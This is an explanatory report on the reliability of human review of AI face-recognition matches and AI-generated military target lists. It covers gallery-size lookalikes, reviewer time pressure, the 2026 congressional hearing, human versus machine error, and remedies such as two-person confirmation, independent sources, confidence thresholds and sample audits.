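A larger gallery is more likely to contain the culprit, but it also contains more strangers who resemble him. If one in a million pairs of strangers look alike to a certain degree, a gallery of 10,000 people has a 1% chance of containing such a lookalike, and a gallery of one million contains one on average. The Michigan database that produced Williams' photograph reportedly held about 49 million pictures, which at that rate would include about 49 lookalikes.

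A larger gallery also makes the best match more convincing. The closest face among 10,000 strangers is roughly a one-in-10,000 resemblance, and among 49 million it is roughly one in 49 million. If the culprit's photograph is not in the gallery, the software may still list the closest-looking stranger first.

A witness is much less useful when software has picked out a suspect because he looks like the culprit. Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time and an ordinary innocent man 5% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds that a suspect is guilty by 12. If software found the innocent man by searching millions of people for a resemblance to the culprit, the witness might pick him 40% of the time, and the multiplier falls to 1.5. If a suspect had a 20% chance of being guilty before the line-up, being picked raises it to 75% in the first case but only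 27% in the second. A detective who does not allow for this will think the case is much stronger than it is.

The same reasoning applies to any search for the closest match, including SKYNET's search of 55 million phones. The more people the software searches, the more the closest innocent match will resemble the target, and the less a reviewer can learn by confirming the resemblance.

### The September 2026 hearing

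Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group in the US House of Representatives that can hold hearings but cannot advance bills, held the hearing under the title *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

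One concern about speed is that analysts have less time to check each target as the number of targets grows. Twenty analysts who each work eight hours a day have 160 hours between them. If software proposes 320 targets a day, they can spend half an hour on each. At 1,000 targets a day they have less than ten minutes for each, and at 5,000 they have less than two. Unless the army hires more analysts or lets targets wait, the time per target shrinks even if nobody orders the analysts to check less carefully.

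Human Rights Watch cites ASGARD, a prototype targeting system that British forces tried out during a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia, as an example of how quickly the number could grow. The British presented it as a way to cut the time needed to find and attack a target from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch argues, much as the ICRC does about autonomous weapons, that an army can't use time pressure it created itself as an excuse.

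Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) adds that AI output looks authoritative, which encourages people to defer to it. Speed and deference reinforce each other, since a reviewer with two minutes can do little except trust the software or reject its proposals blindly.

### The case for the machine

Human soldiers also misidentify people, often with no software involved. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller argue that critics of autonomous weapons study the limits of machines closely but neglect those of soldiers. In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces destroyed 27 of the 35 tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles that the US lost, and friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties. These soldiers were trying to avoid hitting their own side, and they usually had better information about their own forces than about local civilians.

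Trabucco and Heller also state that human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties in the Afghan war. The figure probably refers only to casualties caused by American or allied forces, because the United Nations attributed most civilian casualties in that war to insurgents.

Trabucco and Heller explain such errors by the conditions of combat. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear all impair judgement, and a tank gunner has to identify vehicles while operating the gun and listening to the commander. Soldiers expect to see enemies, so they notice details that fit that expectation. In one experiment, people who held a gun were more likely to mistake an object in someone else's hand for a gun. Trabucco and Heller also imagine women cutting grass with metal sickles where the enemy has recently attacked, and suggest that a frightened soldier might mistake the sickles for rifles.

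The roboticist Ron Arkin expects machines to do better than people partly because a machine doesn't have to protect itself. It can move closer and wait for a clearer view, even at the risk of being destroyed. Arkin also expects machines to avoid "scenario fulfillment", in which people ignore information that does not fit what they expect.

When the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Deferring to the system could have saved 290 people. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite problem in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries contributed to the deaths of three allied aircrew in two incidents, partly because automated systems failed to recognise friendly aircraft and crews habitually relied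 on the automatic settings.

These cases support Trabucco and Heller's conclusion that machines may *eventually* outperform soldiers in some situations. Trabucco and Heller do not claim that machines already do, and they call for research that compares the two task by task. Their argument is strongest for errors of perception, such as mistaking a sickle for a rifle, and much weaker for errors in records. A machine with excellent cameras and no stress or fatigue would still have attacked the school in Minab if it had accepted the building's entry in the records as correct. The watchers in Kabul were far from the danger and had a clear view of the car, so better eyesight would not have helped them identify the driver.

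### Five remedies and the errors they catch

Lawmakers, researchers and police forces have proposed or adopted several ways to make review work better. They catch different errors, as this table shows:

| Remedy | Link error | Status error | Location error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation by two people | Some, if they judge separately | Few, unless they look beyond the record | Few, unless they check the position afresh |
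| A second, independent source | Most, if it shows who the person is | Most, if it is up to date | Most, if someone checks just before acting |
| No action below a confidence level | Weak matches only | Hardly any | Only when the position is visibly uncertain |
| Audits of a sample | Reveal how common they are | Reveal how common they are | Reveal how common they are, if auditors investigate strikes |
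| Slower tempo for fixed targets | Notes attached to the wrong building | Buildings whose use has changed | Wrong coordinates |

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, nobody may act on the identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment has postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

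The rule has large exceptions. EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so the rule may not apply to arrests like Robert Williams'. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

How much a second reviewer helps depends on whether the two work separately. If each independently catches half of the 3,700 errors on the list of 37,000 names, 925 remain. If the second sees the same file and knows that the first has approved it, they may catch only a tenth of what the first missed, which leaves 1,665. A second reviewer who can reject names also adds wrong rejections. If each independently rejects 10% of the correct names, the army loses 6,327 of them, compared with 3,330 with one reviewer.

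The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to help reviewers remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) examines the legal implications of this requirement. A reviewer who is aware of the bias might look harder at a face, but would not know from that awareness alone that the culprit's photograph was missing from the gallery.

A second source that does not share the first one's mistakes can catch all three kinds of error. On a list that is 90% right, the odds that a given man is a fighter are nine to one. If an independent check confirms 80% of fighters and only 10% of other men, passing it raises the odds to 72 to one, or nearly 99%. Of the 3,700 wrong names on the long list, 370 would still pass. The army would also have to refrain from attacking the 6,660 fighters whom the check failed to confirm, at least until it found more evidence.

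A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026 would have commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). That would be better than rereading the same score, but a source that does not use AI is not necessarily independent. An analyst's written report may rest on the same intercepted calls as the software's score, and people compiled the database that described the school in Minab as a military site. Software that compared the target with a public map would have been independent of that database, even if it used AI.

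Detroit's police adopted a stricter rule for face recognition in 2024, when the city settled Williams' lawsuit. Before officers put someone matched by face recognition in a photo line-up, they now need independent evidence that connects the person with the crime. This addresses the weakness in Williams' case, because the resemblance that produced the match can no longer be the only evidence confirming it.

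An agency can forbid action on any match that scores below a set confidence level. This removes errors based on weak links, such as matching two people who share a surname but little else. It does not remove errors that the software scores highly. For example, a target entry for a building may match its coordinates perfectly but describe what stood there ten years ago.

The score must also be accurate. About nine in ten people who score 90% should be correctly identified, and only outside evidence can show whether they are. That proportion can change when a war changes how people use their phones, even if the software stays the same. The rule also needs protection from the people it restrains, since Israeli officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold on days when they had too few targets. Such a rule can also block useful work. In Suresh Babu and Indukuri's test, a rule of this kind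 stopped every wrong action by office agents but more than halved the number of tasks they finished.

Auditing a random sample thoroughly takes far less time than checking every name. At two hours per name, a sample of 300 takes 600 hours, while the full list of 37,000 would take 74,000. If the error rate had doubled from 10% to 20% since the last audit, the auditors would expect to find 60 errors instead of 30, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. An army could require a new audit whenever it lowers a threshold, and stop using the list until the audit is finished.

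An audit of a random sample does not protect any particular person outside the sample, and it often misses rare mistakes. If a list of 1,000 buildings contains one school, a random sample of 100 will miss the school nine times out of ten.

Auditors can test the reviewers as well as the list. Airport security services insert fake images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage to see whether staff notice them. An army could add entries it knows to be false to the queue, with a safeguard that prevents anyone from attacking them, and count how many its analysts reject. It could then use the measured rate instead of guessing that reviewers catch half the errors. The test would also give analysts practice in rejecting entries, which they don't get from a list that is nearly always right.

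A building stays where it is, so an army can usually take another day to verify what it is without losing much military advantage. The extra day helps only if someone uses it to check recent images, public maps or a source in the area. In Minab, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was old, although the building had stood there for years. A slower check could also have caught the wrong coordinates that led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

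Armies could use some of the time the software saves them to review its output. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If the roughly 1,980 people no longer needed for that work divided up a list of 37,000 names and spent half an hour on each, they would finish in a little over nine hours. They would first need training and access to other sources, but a careful review would take only a small share of the time saved.

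The same delay can make a strike on a person more dangerous. While an analyst spends half an hour on a man's file, the man may leave the house and a neighbour's children may come in. An army therefore has to check well in advance who he is and whether he is a fighter, then confirm where he is immediately before the attack. If it cannot confirm his location in time, it has to call off the attack.
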